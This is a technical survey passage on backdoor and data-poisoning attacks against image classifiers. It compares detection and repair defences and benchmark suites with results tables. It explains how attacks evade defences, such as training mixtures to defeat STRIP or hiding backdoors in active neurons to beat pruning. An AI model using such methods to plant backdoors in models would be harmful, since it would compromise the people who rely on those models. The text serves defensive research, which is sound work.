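**STRIP** (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) checks each image as it reaches a trained model. It blends the image with $N$ clean images, one at a time, and examines the model's predictions for the blends. Blending a picture of a frog separately with a truck, a ship and a cat should produce varied and uncertain predictions. If the frog picture contains a trigger that works on any image, the blends contain it too, and the model keeps predicting the target label with high confidence.

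The measure is the average entropy of the predictions,

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_{n,i}\log_2 p_{n,i},$$

where $p_{n,i}$ is the probability of class $i$ for mixture $n$, and $K$ is the number of classes. With ten classes, $H$ runs from 0 for complete certainty to 3.32 for an even guess. STRIP rejects an image if $H$ is too low.

The defender can set the entropy cutoff without seeing a trigger. In one CIFAR-10 test, clean images had a mean entropy of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. If the values follow a normal distribution, 1% of clean images fall below about 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 = 0.27, and Gao and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.28. The filter's false rejection rate is the share of clean images it rejects, and its false acceptance rate is the share of triggered images it lets through.

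The first CIFAR-10 tests of STRIP used a small network with eight convolutional layers and two opaque triggers, one small and one large. The paper gives no poisoning rate for these tests, but both backdoors had an ASR of 100%. STRIP caught all 2,000 triggered images for each trigger, even at a false rejection rate of 0.5%. It also caught every image with a Hello Kitty picture blended over the whole frame at opacity 0.3. Trigger size doesn't affect detection, provided the trigger still works after the mixing.

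A trigger that works on only some classes may stop working when STRIP blends the input with other images. Gao and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 backdoor that made the model label images from seven classes as horses but mostly failed on ships and trucks. The entropies of triggered images were still distributed differently from those of clean images, but a defender without triggered images would not know where to set the cutoff. They describe such attacks as an unsolved problem for STRIP.

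The STRIP paper also tests an attack aimed at STRIP. The attacker blends each poisoned image with ten others, gives the mixtures random labels and adds them to the training set. The ASR stayed at 99.95%, and clean and triggered images had similar entropies. But the entropy of clean images rose above 3.0, close to the maximum, so a defender who checked those values would know something was wrong with the model.

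**SCALE-UP** needs only the predicted label, not the probabilities. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, multiply all the pixel values of an image by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, cap them at the maximum brightness, and count how often the label stays the same:

$$\mathrm{SPC}(x) = \frac{\#\{n \in S : C(n\cdot x) = C(x)\}}{|S|}, \qquad S = \{3,5,7,9,11\},$$

where $C(x)$ is the predicted label. Brightening washes out an ordinary picture and usually changes its label, while a triggered image tends to keep the target label. An image with a high score is suspicious. If the defender has some clean images from each class, the method can also correct for classes that keep their labels unusually often.

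The table compares the two filters on CIFAR-10, using ResNet models and poisoning rates of 5% to 10%. The score is the AUROC, the probability that the filter rates a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. SCALE-UP had no access to clean images in this comparison.

| Attack | STRIP | SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.989 | 0.971 |
| Label-consistent | 0.941 | 0.947 |
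| Sample-specific | 0.498 | 0.945 |
| WaNet | 0.475 | 0.918 |
| Trigger that works on only some classes | 0.617 | 0.971 |

STRIP is slightly better than SCALE-UP on BadNets but fails on WaNet and the sample-specific attack. SCALE-UP assumes that the model has overfitted to the trigger, and Guo and colleagues warn that detection may degrade sharply when the ASR is low. They also found that it can fail on simple tasks such as handwritten digits, where the model's confidence is just as high on clean images as on poisoned ones.

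At low poisoning rates, a detector's score can also depend on which triggered images are counted. With 0.4% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the ASR of a BadNets model was below 70%. SCALE-UP's AUROC was above 0.95 when the test counted only triggered images that received the target label, but dropped to 0.8 when it counted all triggered images. Missing a triggered image that the model still classifies correctly does no harm, so researchers should state which images they counted.

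### Repairing the neurons

**Fine-Pruning** (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) removes neurons that clean images barely activate. The defender runs clean images through the model and records the average output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. The defender then deletes neurons, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean images falls by more than a set amount, and briefly trains the pruned model on clean images.

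Fine-Pruning's two steps, pruning and then training on clean inputs, make up for each other's weaknesses. Training alone barely changes neurons that clean inputs don't activate, so a backdoor stored in them survives. In a speech model, training alone reduced the ASR only from 77% to 44%, while pruning before training reduced it to 2%. An attacker can defeat pruning alone by forcing the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs also activate and leaving the inactive ones as decoys. Training on clean inputs can then change the backdoor's neurons. Against this attack, Fine-Pruning cut the speech model's ASR from 78% to 0%.

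**Adversarial Neuron Pruning** chooses neurons by their sensitivity, not their silence. It uses the same kind of noise as BAN, which pushes many of a backdoored model's errors towards the target label. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, look for a mask $m$, with a value from 0 to 1 for each neuron, that keeps the model accurate both with and without the worst such noise:

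$$\min_{m}\Bigl[\alpha\,\mathcal L(m\odot w,\,b) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\xi}\mathcal L\bigl((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases, $\delta$ and $\xi$ are the noise, $\mathcal L$ is the loss on clean images, and $\alpha$ balances the two aims. The defender then deletes the neurons with the smallest mask values. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so a few hundred images are enough to fit the mask.

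With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, Adversarial Neuron Pruning cut the attack success rate (ASR) of a BadNets ResNet-18 from 99.97% to 0.45%, and clean accuracy from 93.7% to 90.2%. Wu and Wang also tried ordinary training on the same 500 images. With a high learning rate, it lowered the ASR by an average of 94.6 percentage points over six attacks, compared with 96.4 for pruning. But it also lowered clean accuracy by 7.0 points, compared with 1.5 for pruning.

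In **Neural Attention Distillation**, the defender makes two copies of the backdoored model and trains one on a small set of clean images to serve as a teacher. The second copy then trains on the same images, with a penalty if its attention maps differ from the teacher's. An attention map shows how strongly a layer responds to each part of the picture, so the penalty is meant to stop the model from concentrating on the trigger. *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) reports that training with this penalty removes backdoors far more effectively than ordinary training or pruning.

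The teacher starts out backdoored, so the method relies on training with clean images to weaken the trigger's effect on it. *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that models repaired this way still have a noticeable ASR and lower clean accuracy. The paper's own version also matches the relations between attention maps.

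### Training safely on poisoned data

**Anti-Backdoor Learning** is for someone who has to train on a suspect dataset and has no clean one. It relies on the network learning poisoned images faster than clean ones. When Li, Koren and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones in all nine attacks they plotted. In six of them, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data.

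Simply picking the images with the lowest loss does not work well, because a model soon learns many easy clean images too. The first stage of training therefore uses a modified loss,

$$\operatorname{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot \ell, \qquad \gamma = 0.5,$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary cross-entropy of an image. While $\ell$ is above 0.5, training lowers it as usual. Once it drops below 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 61% for the given label, the sign flips and training pushes it back up. Clean images hover around this level, while the poisoned ones break through it. The full procedure is:

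1. Train for 20 passes with the modified loss.
2. Set aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which is 500 images on CIFAR-10.
3. Train normally on the whole dataset for 60 passes to recover accuracy.
4. For the last 20 passes, lower the loss on the remaining images while raising it on the 500, which breaks the link between trigger and target label.

For a BadNets attack with a small grid pattern and 10% poisoning, all 500 isolated images were poisoned. With the ordinary loss, only 26% were. The ASR fell from 100% to 3.0%, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 85.4% to 86.1%. Some of that gain may come from random crops and flips, which Li, Koren and colleagues used in step 3 but not when training the undefended model. On a completely clean training set, the method lowered accuracy from 89.1% to 88.4%, a small drop to accept when you don't know whether the data is poisoned.

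The table shows the ASR, in percent, remaining after each defence in two CIFAR-10 comparisons. Every attack had an ASR above 94% before defence. Wu and Wang used ResNet-18, while Li, Koren and colleagues used a small WideResNet and 10% poisoning.

| Attack | Fine-Pruning, Wu and Wang | Adversarial Neuron Pruning, Wu and Wang | Fine-Pruning, Li, Koren and colleagues | Neural Attention Distillation, Li, Koren and colleagues | Anti-Backdoor Learning, Li, Koren and colleagues |
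|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5.3 | 0.5 | 99.98 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Blended | 65.4 | 0.5 | 85.6 | 4.6 | 16.2 |
| SIG | 0.3 | 0.3 | 76.3 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Label-consistent | 3.4 | 4.0 | 55.0 | 16.1 | 0.0 |
| Input-aware | 20.7 | 0.9 | 87.2 | 22.5 | 18.5 |

Fine-Pruning almost removes BadNets in one comparison and has no effect on it in the other. The two comparisons use different networks, clean data and rules for when to stop pruning, yet a survey could report either result as Fine-Pruning's score on "BadNets, CIFAR-10". Adversarial Neuron Pruning and Anti-Backdoor Learning were never tested on the same model, so the table doesn't show that Adversarial Neuron Pruning is better against Blended. Anti-Backdoor Learning and Neural Attention Distillation were tested on the same model, but the same six people developed both methods.

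Li, Koren and colleagues also list a poisoning rate of 10% for two clean-label attacks, SIG and label-consistent. If that is a share of the whole training set, every image of the target class carried the trigger. When they ran both attacks at 1%, the undefended ASRs were only 62% and 54%, and Anti-Backdoor Learning reduced them to almost zero.

Step 4 can also repair a finished model if the defender has a trigger to unlearn. Li, Koren and colleagues added triggers reconstructed by Neural Cleanse to 500 clean images and raised the model's loss on those images. The ASR fell to 0.1% for BadNets and 1.2% for Blended.

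### Inputs, outputs and scores

| Method | What the defender needs | What the method returns | Proper score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | Suspect training set, a limit on the poison per class, means to retrain | A filtered training set | Share of poison caught and of clean images lost; then ASR and clean accuracy after retraining |
| Activation Clustering | Suspect training set, means to train | A suspect cluster in each class, or none | Same as above, plus clean classes wrongly flagged |
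| STRIP | The model's probabilities, some clean images | Accept or reject, for each input | False acceptance at a stated false rejection rate |
| SCALE-UP | The model's predicted labels | A suspicion score for each input | AUROC, or the same two error rates |
| Fine-Pruning, Adversarial Neuron Pruning, Neural Attention Distillation | The model's weights, some clean images | A repaired model | ASR, clean accuracy and robust accuracy, before and after |
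| Anti-Backdoor Learning | Suspect training set, control of training | A newly trained model | The same three percentages, against ordinary training on the same data |
| Neural Cleanse, as a detector | The model's weights, some clean images | A verdict on the model and a possible trigger | Detections and false alarms over a model pool |

A single ASR column can't rank these methods, because only some of them change the model. Tests in Anti-Backdoor Learning show how misleading the column can be for a filter. The method isolated 500 images with 100% precision, but 4,500 poisoned images stayed in the training set. When Li, Koren and colleagues removed the 500 and trained a new model from scratch, the ASR was still 100%, compared with 3.0% when they used the same images for unlearning. Because the isolated images were the same in both tests, the difference in ASR came from how they were used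 and not from how well the filter found them.

STRIP leaves the backdoor in place, so the model's ASR was still 100% in the CIFAR-10 tests where the filter stopped every triggered image. A tester could instead count an attack as successful only if the triggered image passes the filter and receives the target label. STRIP's ASR in those tests would then be 0%, but a filter that rejects every image would also score 0%, so this ASR is only informative alongside the false rejection rate.

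A model detector has the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a table lists an ASR of zero for each backdoored model the detector flags, since nobody would use a flagged model, and the original ASR for each one it misses. A detector that flags every model, as UNICORN did with its default settings, would then rank first.

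## Benchmark suites and their default settings

The two sets of Fine-Pruning results disagree partly because each research group wrote its own code and chose its own settings. A benchmark suite reduces this problem by running many attacks and defences from one code base. The suites TrojanZoo, BackdoorBench and BackdoorBox all support CIFAR-10.

| | TrojanZoo | BackdoorBench, 2022 | BackdoorBench, 2024 | BackdoorBox |
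|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 8 | 8 | 20 | 13 |
| Defences | 14 | 9 | 32 | 10 |
| Neural Cleanse | As a detector | As a repair | As a repair | Not included |
| Metrics | 6 for attacks, 10 for defences | Clean accuracy, ASR, robust accuracy | The same three and two combined scores | Include ASR, clean accuracy and precision |
| Published results | CIFAR-10 and other image sets | 8,000 combinations | 11,492 combinations | None in the paper |

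### TrojanZoo

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) assume in *TrojanZoo* that the attacker publishes a pre-trained model that other people build into their own systems. Their BadNets attack therefore trains a clean model further on triggered images. For each attack and setting, they make ten backdoored models and test each with 100 triggered images.

TrojanZoo has the most useful metrics for studying Neural Cleanse as a detector. It reports the anomaly index, the norm of the reconstructed mask, the running time, and the overlap between the reconstructed and planted masks. The overlap is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one.

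The main CIFAR-10 comparison uses a 3-by-3 trigger with a "transparency" $\alpha$ of 0.8. Taken literally, the formula for adding the trigger makes the pattern stronger as $\alpha$ rises. In the experiments, the pattern gets weaker as $\alpha$ rises, so 0.8 must mean an opacity of 0.2. BackdoorBench also has a setting called alpha, but there 0.2 means an opacity of 0.2.

At this opacity, BadNets had an ASR of 72.4% and the Trojaning Attack 91.5%. Latent Backdoor, which shapes the model's internal features so that the backdoor survives later training, reached 100%, as did Input-Model Co-optimization, which adjusts the trigger and the model together. When Pang and colleagues then trained every layer further on clean data, the ASR fell to 30.4% for BadNets and 27.1% for the Trojaning Attack, but only to 95.3% for Latent Backdoor and 88.7% for Input-Model Co-optimization.

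In a separate test of defences, Fine-Pruning cut the ASR of the BadNets attack from 93.3% to 10.4%, but the Input-Model Co-optimization attack still had an ASR of 73.1% after Fine-Pruning. Adversarial retraining, which trains the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels, reduced both attacks' ASR to about 10%.

An ASR of 10% in TrojanZoo probably means that the backdoor no longer works at all. One attack that failed in the main comparison scored 10.3% on CIFAR-10 and 1.0% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. A clean model would get about the same scores if the test images included the target class. BackdoorBench leaves that class out, so a backdoor that doesn't work usually scores much closer to zero there.

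The same defence name can also refer to different procedures in different suites. In TrojanZoo, Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures check inputs while the model is in use, but in BackdoorBench they clean the training set.

### BackdoorBench

Wu and colleagues ran eight attacks against nine defences at five poisoning rates, on five networks and four datasets. The total of 8,000 includes the runs without a defence:

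$$8 \times (9+1) \times 5 \times 5 \times 4 = 8{,}000.$$

Of the suite's "pairs", 800 are undefended models and 7,200 test a defence. The datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, German traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet. Wu and colleagues left out methods with many settings or steps that were hard to reproduce, so the suite favours simpler methods.

These are the main defaults on CIFAR-10, which Wu and colleagues list in their supplement:

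- **Training:** 100 passes through the data in batches of 128, with random seed 0.
- **Target label:** class 0, which is airplane.
- **BadNets:** an opaque white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the bottom right corner.
- **Blended:** the Hello Kitty picture at an opacity of 0.2.
- **Clean data for repairs:** 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images.
- **Neural Cleanse:** 80 passes to search for each trigger, then unlearning with the trigger on a fifth of the clean images.

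Neural Cleanse's repair step is more likely to be unlearning than pruning. The supplement describes it as pruning, but the method's settings include the share of images used for unlearning and no setting for pruning. The main paper also groups Neural Cleanse with the defences that retrain on clean data.

The clean images used for repair seem to come from the backdoored model's training data. In one test of the label-consistent attack, the model classified 99% of them correctly before any repair, compared with 93% of the test images. Images the model wasn't trained on might change it more, and so repair it better.

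#### Results at a 10% poisoning rate

The table shows results for PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18. Each cell gives clean accuracy / ASR / robust accuracy, rounded to whole percentages. Fine-tuning means further training on the clean images alone.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Neural Cleanse | Fine-Pruning | Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Spectral Signatures | Anti-Backdoor Learning |
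|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91 / 95 / 5 | 90 / 1 / 89 | 89 / 1 / 89 | 91 / 57 / 42 | 84 / 1 / 84 | 90 / 92 / 7 | 83 / 0 / 89 |
| Blended | 93 / 100 / 0 | 93 / 96 / 4 | 93 / 100 / 0 | 93 / 99 / 1 | 87 / 2 / 61 | 90 / 100 / 0 | 77 / 1 / 65 |
| Label-consistent | 85 / 100 / 0 | 91 / 11 / 60 | 90 / 7 / 62 | 90 / 0 / 13 | 82 / 5 / 50 | 84 / 100 / 0 | 72 / 0 / 59 |
| SIG | 84 / 98 / 2 | 91 / 2 / 70 | 84 / 98 / 2 | 89 / 26 / 21 | 78 / 0 / 49 | 83 / 92 / 7 | 58 / 0 / 60 |
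| Low-frequency | 93 / 99 / 1 | 92 / 78 / 19 | 92 / 1 / 87 | 93 / 99 / 1 | 85 / 1 / 83 | 93 / 99 / 1 | 82 / 0 / 85 |
| Sample-specific | 93 / 98 / 2 | 92 / 75 / 23 | 91 / 1 / 87 | 93 / 84 / 15 | 87 / 0 / 80 | 90 / 91 / 9 | 81 / 0 / 85 |
| Input-aware | 91 / 98 / 2 | 93 / 2 / 91 | 93 / 1 / 91 | 92 / 0 / 45 | 90 / 2 / 87 | 91 / 90 / 9 | 63 / 90 / 6 |
| WaNet | 91 / 90 / 10 | 93 / 17 / 78 | 92 / 8 / 85 | 91 / 1 / 70 | 86 / 0 / 87 | 92 / 90 / 9 | 83 / 0 / 86 |

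For Blended and SIG, the results for Neural Cleanse match the undefended results to two decimal places. Neural Cleanse evidently classified these two models as clean and never tried to repair them. The ASRs of 100% and 98% therefore reflect failed detection and don't measure how well the repair works.

The fine-tuning column is the control, as in the 2019 experiments. On BadNets, fine-tuning on clean images alone reduced the ASR to 1.5%, so the reconstructed trigger can account for little of the drop to 1.3% after Neural Cleanse. The same is true of the input-aware attack. But on the low-frequency and sample-specific attacks, fine-tuning left an ASR of 75% or more, while Neural Cleanse reduced it to about 1%. On SIG, fine-tuning would have repaired the model that Neural Cleanse failed to flag.

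Each cell comes from one training run, and Wu and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse's detection results were unstable across repeated runs. The results also varied with the network architecture. On VGG-19, Neural Cleanse reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of Blended from 99.1% to 1.8%, but left the label-consistent, SIG, sample-specific, input-aware and WaNet models essentially unchanged.

Fine-Pruning has the lowest robust accuracy of any successful repair in the table. Against the label-consistent attack, it cut the ASR to 0.4%, but the model classified only 13% of triggered images correctly. Fine-tuning left the ASR at 11%, but the model classified 60% of triggered images correctly.

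Anti-Backdoor Learning has a different weakness. On BadNets, its accuracy is 83% on clean images (clean accuracy) but 89% on images with a trigger (robust accuracy). The triggered test images include no airplanes, so the unlearning step probably caused the gap by damaging the airplane class. If the model is equally accurate on the other nine classes with and without the trigger, it recognises only about 32% of clean airplane images.

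The label-consistent and SIG rows describe an extreme case, because a clean-label attacker who poisons 10% of the training set has to put the trigger on all 5,000 airplanes. The model then has no ordinary airplanes to train on, which probably explains why clean accuracy is about 84% without a defense, since misclassifying every test airplane lowers accuracy by ten percentage points. Fine-tuning uses some ordinary airplanes, and clean accuracy rises to 91%.

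Some models in the full tables have no working backdoor. For example, BadNets on EfficientNet-B3 had an ASR of only 9.5% before any defense, and clean accuracy was 57%. Fine-Pruning lowered the ASR to 3.9%, but this isn't evidence that it can remove a backdoor.

### The 2024 version

Wu and colleagues later added 12 attacks, including the Trojaning Attack and Bpp, and 23 defences, including STRIP and SCALE-UP. They replaced three of the five networks with two newer ones, ConvNeXt-tiny and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They also modified VGG-19 by adding batch normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside a network during training.

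The evaluation covers only part of the suite, with 12 attacks and 16 defences on four networks and four datasets, at five poisoning rates. A full grid would have 15,360 combinations, but the evaluation includes 11,492, so about a quarter are missing. Some defences, such as Adversarial Neuron Pruning, need batch normalisation layers, which could explain part of the gap. The limit on clean-label poisoning could also contribute.

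The new version has two combined scores. The defence effectiveness rate (DER) rewards a fall in ASR and penalises a loss of clean accuracy:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \text{fall in ASR}) - \max(0, \text{fall in clean accuracy}) + 1}{2}.$$

The robust improvement rate (RIR) has the same form but replaces the fall in ASR with the rise in robust accuracy. Both metrics run from 0 to 1, and a defence that does nothing scores 0.5 on each.

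DER and RIR can differ widely for the same defense. When Fine-Pruning is applied to the label-consistent attack, ASR falls by 99.5 percentage points and clean accuracy rises, so DER is 0.997, almost perfect. Robust accuracy rises by only 13 points, so RIR is 0.57. A repair that ruined the BadNets model by making it label every image a truck would also have a DER of 0.57, which is higher than the DER for leaving the model alone. A table should therefore still include the three original percentages: clean accuracy, ASR and robust accuracy.

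In the 2024 results, most defences had a high DER on BadNets, but most had a low DER on Blended on all four datasets. Blended is therefore a much harder test for a new defence, though both attacks date from the same year.

### BackdoorBox

*BackdoorBox* (Li, Ya and colleagues, 2023) describes a toolbox without a leaderboard. Users can supply their own images and networks and extract intermediate results, such as the poisoned dataset or the repaired model. The 13 attacks include BadNets, Blended, WaNet and the label-consistent attack. The ten defences include pruning, Neural Attention Distillation, Anti-Backdoor Learning and Spectral Signatures, but none of them tests whether a model contains a backdoor, so users would have to add Neural Cleanse to compare it with these defences.

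The toolbox also lets the user choose when to add the trigger during image processing. Random crops and flips can disable a corner trigger added before them, but not one added afterwards. Li and colleagues say that most other code adds the trigger only at the end.

### Choosing a suite in 2026

The papers describe TrojanZoo as it stood in February 2022, BackdoorBox in February 2023 and BackdoorBench in 2024. BackdoorBox's developers promised further updates, and BackdoorBench's called it a long-term project with a stable team, but the code may no longer be maintained or run with current software. Before adopting a suite, a researcher should check its recent changes and open bug reports, and record the exact version used.

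BackdoorBench is the easiest suite to check. Its website offers the poisoned images and trained models for download, so researchers can test a new defence on the same models that Wu and colleagues used. A new installation should also roughly reproduce the published BadNets result at a 10% poisoning rate, with clean accuracy of 91.3%, ASR of 95.0% and robust accuracy of 4.7%. The 2022 code's licence forbids commercial use.

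### The same attack in three suites

"BadNets on CIFAR-10" means something different in each suite. The table uses TrojanZoo's main comparison, BackdoorBench's 2022 defaults and the worked example for BackdoorBox.

| Setting | TrojanZoo | BackdoorBench | BackdoorBox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 3 by 3 | 3 by 3 | 3 by 3 |
| Colour and position | Adjustable | White, bottom right | White, bottom right |
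| Opacity | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mask norm | 1.8 | 9 | 9 |
| Poisoning rate | Adjustable | 0.1% to 10% | 5% |
| Network | ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 or VGG-13 | PreAct-ResNet18 and four others | ResNet-18 |
| Training | Further training of a clean model | 100 passes from scratch | 200 passes from scratch |
| Undefended ASR | 72.4% | 95.0% at a 10% rate | No published result |

Opacity probably accounts for much of the difference in attack success rate (ASR), because an opaque 3-by-3 trigger in TrojanZoo reached 94.5%. The target labels also differ (airplane in BackdoorBench, automobile in the BackdoorBox example), which could affect how Neural Cleanse compares trigger sizes.

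The difference is much larger for the attack from Chen and colleagues' 2017 paper. BackdoorBench's version, Blended, spreads a faint cartoon over the whole image and reaches an ASR of 99.9% at a 10% poisoning rate. TrojanZoo's version, Targeted Backdoor, puts a small trigger in a random position. With a 3-by-3 trigger at opacity 0.2, its ASR was 11.5%, barely above what a clean model would score.

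Augmentation (random crops and flips during training) is harder to compare. In 2022, Wu and colleagues wrote that they used none. In 2024, they again described their training as basic, but suggested that the model learned BadNets slowly because augmentation disrupted the attack's small patch. The 2022 clean accuracy of 93.9% for PreAct-ResNet18 is also high for training without augmentation. Anyone who needs to match these results should check the code.

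### Fixed or tuned settings

BackdoorBench uses the same settings for a method in almost all its tests. Wu and colleagues give two reasons for not searching for the best settings each time. The search would take a lot of computation, because most methods have several settings, and the best values can change with the dataset, the network and the opposing method. Comparing best results could also be unfair and of little practical use, because a real defender doesn't know which attack to expect and has no rule for finding the best values. Wu and colleagues argue that sensitivity to settings should count as part of a method's performance.

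They tuned some methods once. If the original paper recommended a value, they used it. Otherwise they searched for values that gave results close to the published ones in the same setting, and kept those values for all other tests.

A fixed default setting can make a good method look bad. The Spectral Signatures result is a likely example. Wu and colleagues set the "percentile of backdoor data" to 85%. If this means that the filter removes the highest-scoring 15% of each class, it can remove about 1,500 of the roughly 10,000 images labelled "airplane" in the BadNets test, of which about 5,000 carry the trigger. Even a perfect ranking would leave some 3,500 poisoned images, far more than a dirty-label attack needs. The ASR of 92% would then mainly reflect the setting.

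Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained vision transformer on poisoned CIFAR-10 images, using the settings they had chosen for other kinds of network. In the BadNets test, fine-tuning on clean images as a defence then cut the model's clean accuracy from 94.6% to 42.0%, and Neural Cleanse cut it to 36.1%. They conclude that defences for older networks may not suit transformers. But an unsuitable learning rate could also cause such a large drop, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

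The benchmarks' own sensitivity tests give evidence for both sides. BackdoorBench fixes Anti-Backdoor Learning's loss threshold, $\gamma$, at 0.5. The table shows clean accuracy / attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 for five values of $\gamma$. The default mask density for the input-aware attack is 0.032.

| $\gamma$ | BadNets, one pixel | Input-aware, density 0.032 | Input-aware, density 0.096 |
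|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83.5 / 0.0 | 61.3 / 95.9 | 88.0 / 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 82.1 / 0.1 | 78.6 / 93.3 | 34.6 / 99.8 |
| 0.9 | 83.7 / 0.0 | 48.2 / 100.0 | 10.2 / 100.0 |
| 1.3 | 10.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 98.6 | 15.3 / 99.9 |
| 1.7 | 8.5 / 99.7 | 49.4 / 25.1 | 82.0 / 0.0 |

At a density of 0.096, the defence looks useless with the fixed value of 0.5, but a value of 0.1 removes the backdoor almost completely. No value works in all three columns. A value of 1.7 does best against the input-aware attack but ruins the model in the one-pixel test.

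A defender who doesn't know the attack could still do better than a fixed value by trying all five and keeping the model with the highest clean accuracy on a small set of trusted images. This would remove the backdoor in the first and last columns. In the middle column, the defender would choose 0.5, which leaves an ASR of 93.3%.

This kind of tuning is fair because it uses only information that a defender could have, whereas choosing the value with the lowest ASR requires the attacker's trigger. A benchmark could give every method the same number of attempts under this rule and also report the result with default settings. That would take five times as much computation in this example, but it would distinguish methods that are hard to tune from methods that do not work.

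The 2022 BackdoorBench paper gives a fixed pruning threshold of 0.2 for Adversarial Neuron Pruning, but its supplement allows pruning until clean accuracy has dropped by 10%. In the sensitivity tests, a threshold of 0.2 left BadNets with an ASR of 8.1% and clean accuracy of 86.9%. The full results table lists 0.7% and 84.2% for the same attack, so those results probably come from the second rule. Wu and Wang's original test reached a similar ASR but kept clean accuracy at 90.2%. Researchers who use the BackdoorBench settings for this defence therefore need to state which rule they applied.

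## How trigger size, opacity and poisoning rate change the results

An attacker can strengthen a backdoor by making the trigger more conspicuous or by poisoning more images. On an undefended model, either change usually raises the ASR until it is close to 100%. After a defence is applied, either change can raise or lower the ASR, so the same defence can look excellent at one trigger setting or poisoning rate and useless at another.

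### Patch size

Wu and colleagues varied the white BadNets square on CIFAR-10 from a single pixel to 5 by 5 pixels. The 3-by-3 row matches their main results at a 10% poisoning rate, so the other rows presumably use that rate too. The threshold for Adversarial Neuron Pruning is 0.2 here, and the loss threshold for Anti-Backdoor Learning is the usual 0.5. All figures are percentages.

| Patch | Clean accuracy, PreAct-ResNet18 | ASR, PreAct-ResNet18 | ASR after Adversarial Neuron Pruning, PreAct-ResNet18 | ASR, VGG-19 | ASR after Anti-Backdoor Learning, VGG-19 |
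|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 by 1 | 88.8 | 64.6 | 38.1 | 76.4 | 45.7 |
| 2 by 2 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 17.9 | 93.8 | 89.3 |
| 3 by 3 | 91.3 | 95.0 | 8.1 | 95.8 | 90.5 |
| 4 by 4 | 92.1 | 96.9 | 5.0 | 96.7 | 92.6 |
| 5 by 5 | 93.2 | 97.9 | 6.3 | 97.0 | 96.7 |

On PreAct-ResNet18, enlarging the trigger from one pixel to nine raises the undefended ASR by 30 points, but going from nine to 25 adds only three. Clean accuracy also rises by 4.4 points from one pixel to 25. The one-pixel trigger probably does worse because a single white pixel often occurs in ordinary photographs, so the model can't rely on it. Many of the 5,000 poisoned images then act as labelling errors, which lower clean accuracy.

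The one-pixel trigger is the weakest attack on the undefended PreAct-ResNet18, but it is the hardest for Adversarial Neuron Pruning to remove at a threshold of 0.2. At a threshold of 0.4, the ASR is at most 2.2% for every patch, and clean accuracy is between 81% and 85%.

Anti-Backdoor Learning on VGG-19 shows the opposite pattern, with larger patches surviving better. Even the one-pixel result is not much of a success, since clean accuracy fell from 86% to 71%. On PreAct-ResNet18, the same defence cut the ASR to almost zero for all five patches. Whether larger triggers are easier to remove therefore depends on the combination of defence and network.

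A trigger can also become more effective without covering more pixels or changing them more. SIG's wave always covers the whole image and its height doesn't depend on the number of cycles, but the ASR rose from 48% with one cycle to 97% with four. After Adversarial Neuron Pruning at a threshold of 0.2, the ASR was highest with three cycles, at 25%, and was 2% with five.

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) found that patch size can distort comparisons between attacks. The paper tested two clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10, the label-consistent attack and the hidden-trigger attack. The hidden-trigger attack slightly alters training images until their internal features resemble those of images with a patch, so the patch itself never appears in the training set. The paper's success rate is the share of successful trials, usually out of 100, each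 with a randomly chosen target image. This rate has a wider margin of error than an ordinary ASR, which is measured on a whole test set.

| Patch | Label-consistent, success | Hidden-trigger, success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 86% | 20% |
| 5 by 5 | 97% | 33% |
| 8 by 8 | 100% | 69% |

The original papers used a 3-by-3 patch for the label-consistent attack and an 8-by-8 patch for the hidden-trigger attack. At those sizes, the results are 86% and 69%, a gap of 17 points. With a 3-by-3 patch for both, the gap is 66 points. The two attacks also used different networks and training procedures, so even the comparison at equal patch size doesn't isolate the effect of the attack method.

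An attack's success also depends on how much it distorts the training images. When Schwarzschild and colleagues halved the limit on the change to each colour value, from 16 to 8, the label-consistent attack's success rate fell from 86% to 10%, while the hidden-trigger attack's fell only from 69% to 59%. Normalising the images and adding random crops and flips reduced the rates to 1% and 11%, respectively. In their final benchmark, which used 500 poisoned images, a limit of 8, a 5-by-5 patch and three common networks trained from scratch, the rates were 1.0% and 2.7%. An attack that works reliably in its original paper may therefore almost never work under ordinary training.

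#### A larger patch that was weaker

A larger trigger does not always make an attack stronger. Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, attacked networks that sort unlabelled images into groups. They poisoned 10% of ImageNet-10, a set of 13,000 photographs in ten categories. The attack tries to make the network put triggered images in the wrong groups, so lower clustering accuracy on those images means a stronger attack. Accuracy on triggered images was 82.9% with a 40-by-40 patch, 73.3% with 50 by 50 and 79.4% with 60 by 60, compared with 89.0% for a clean network.

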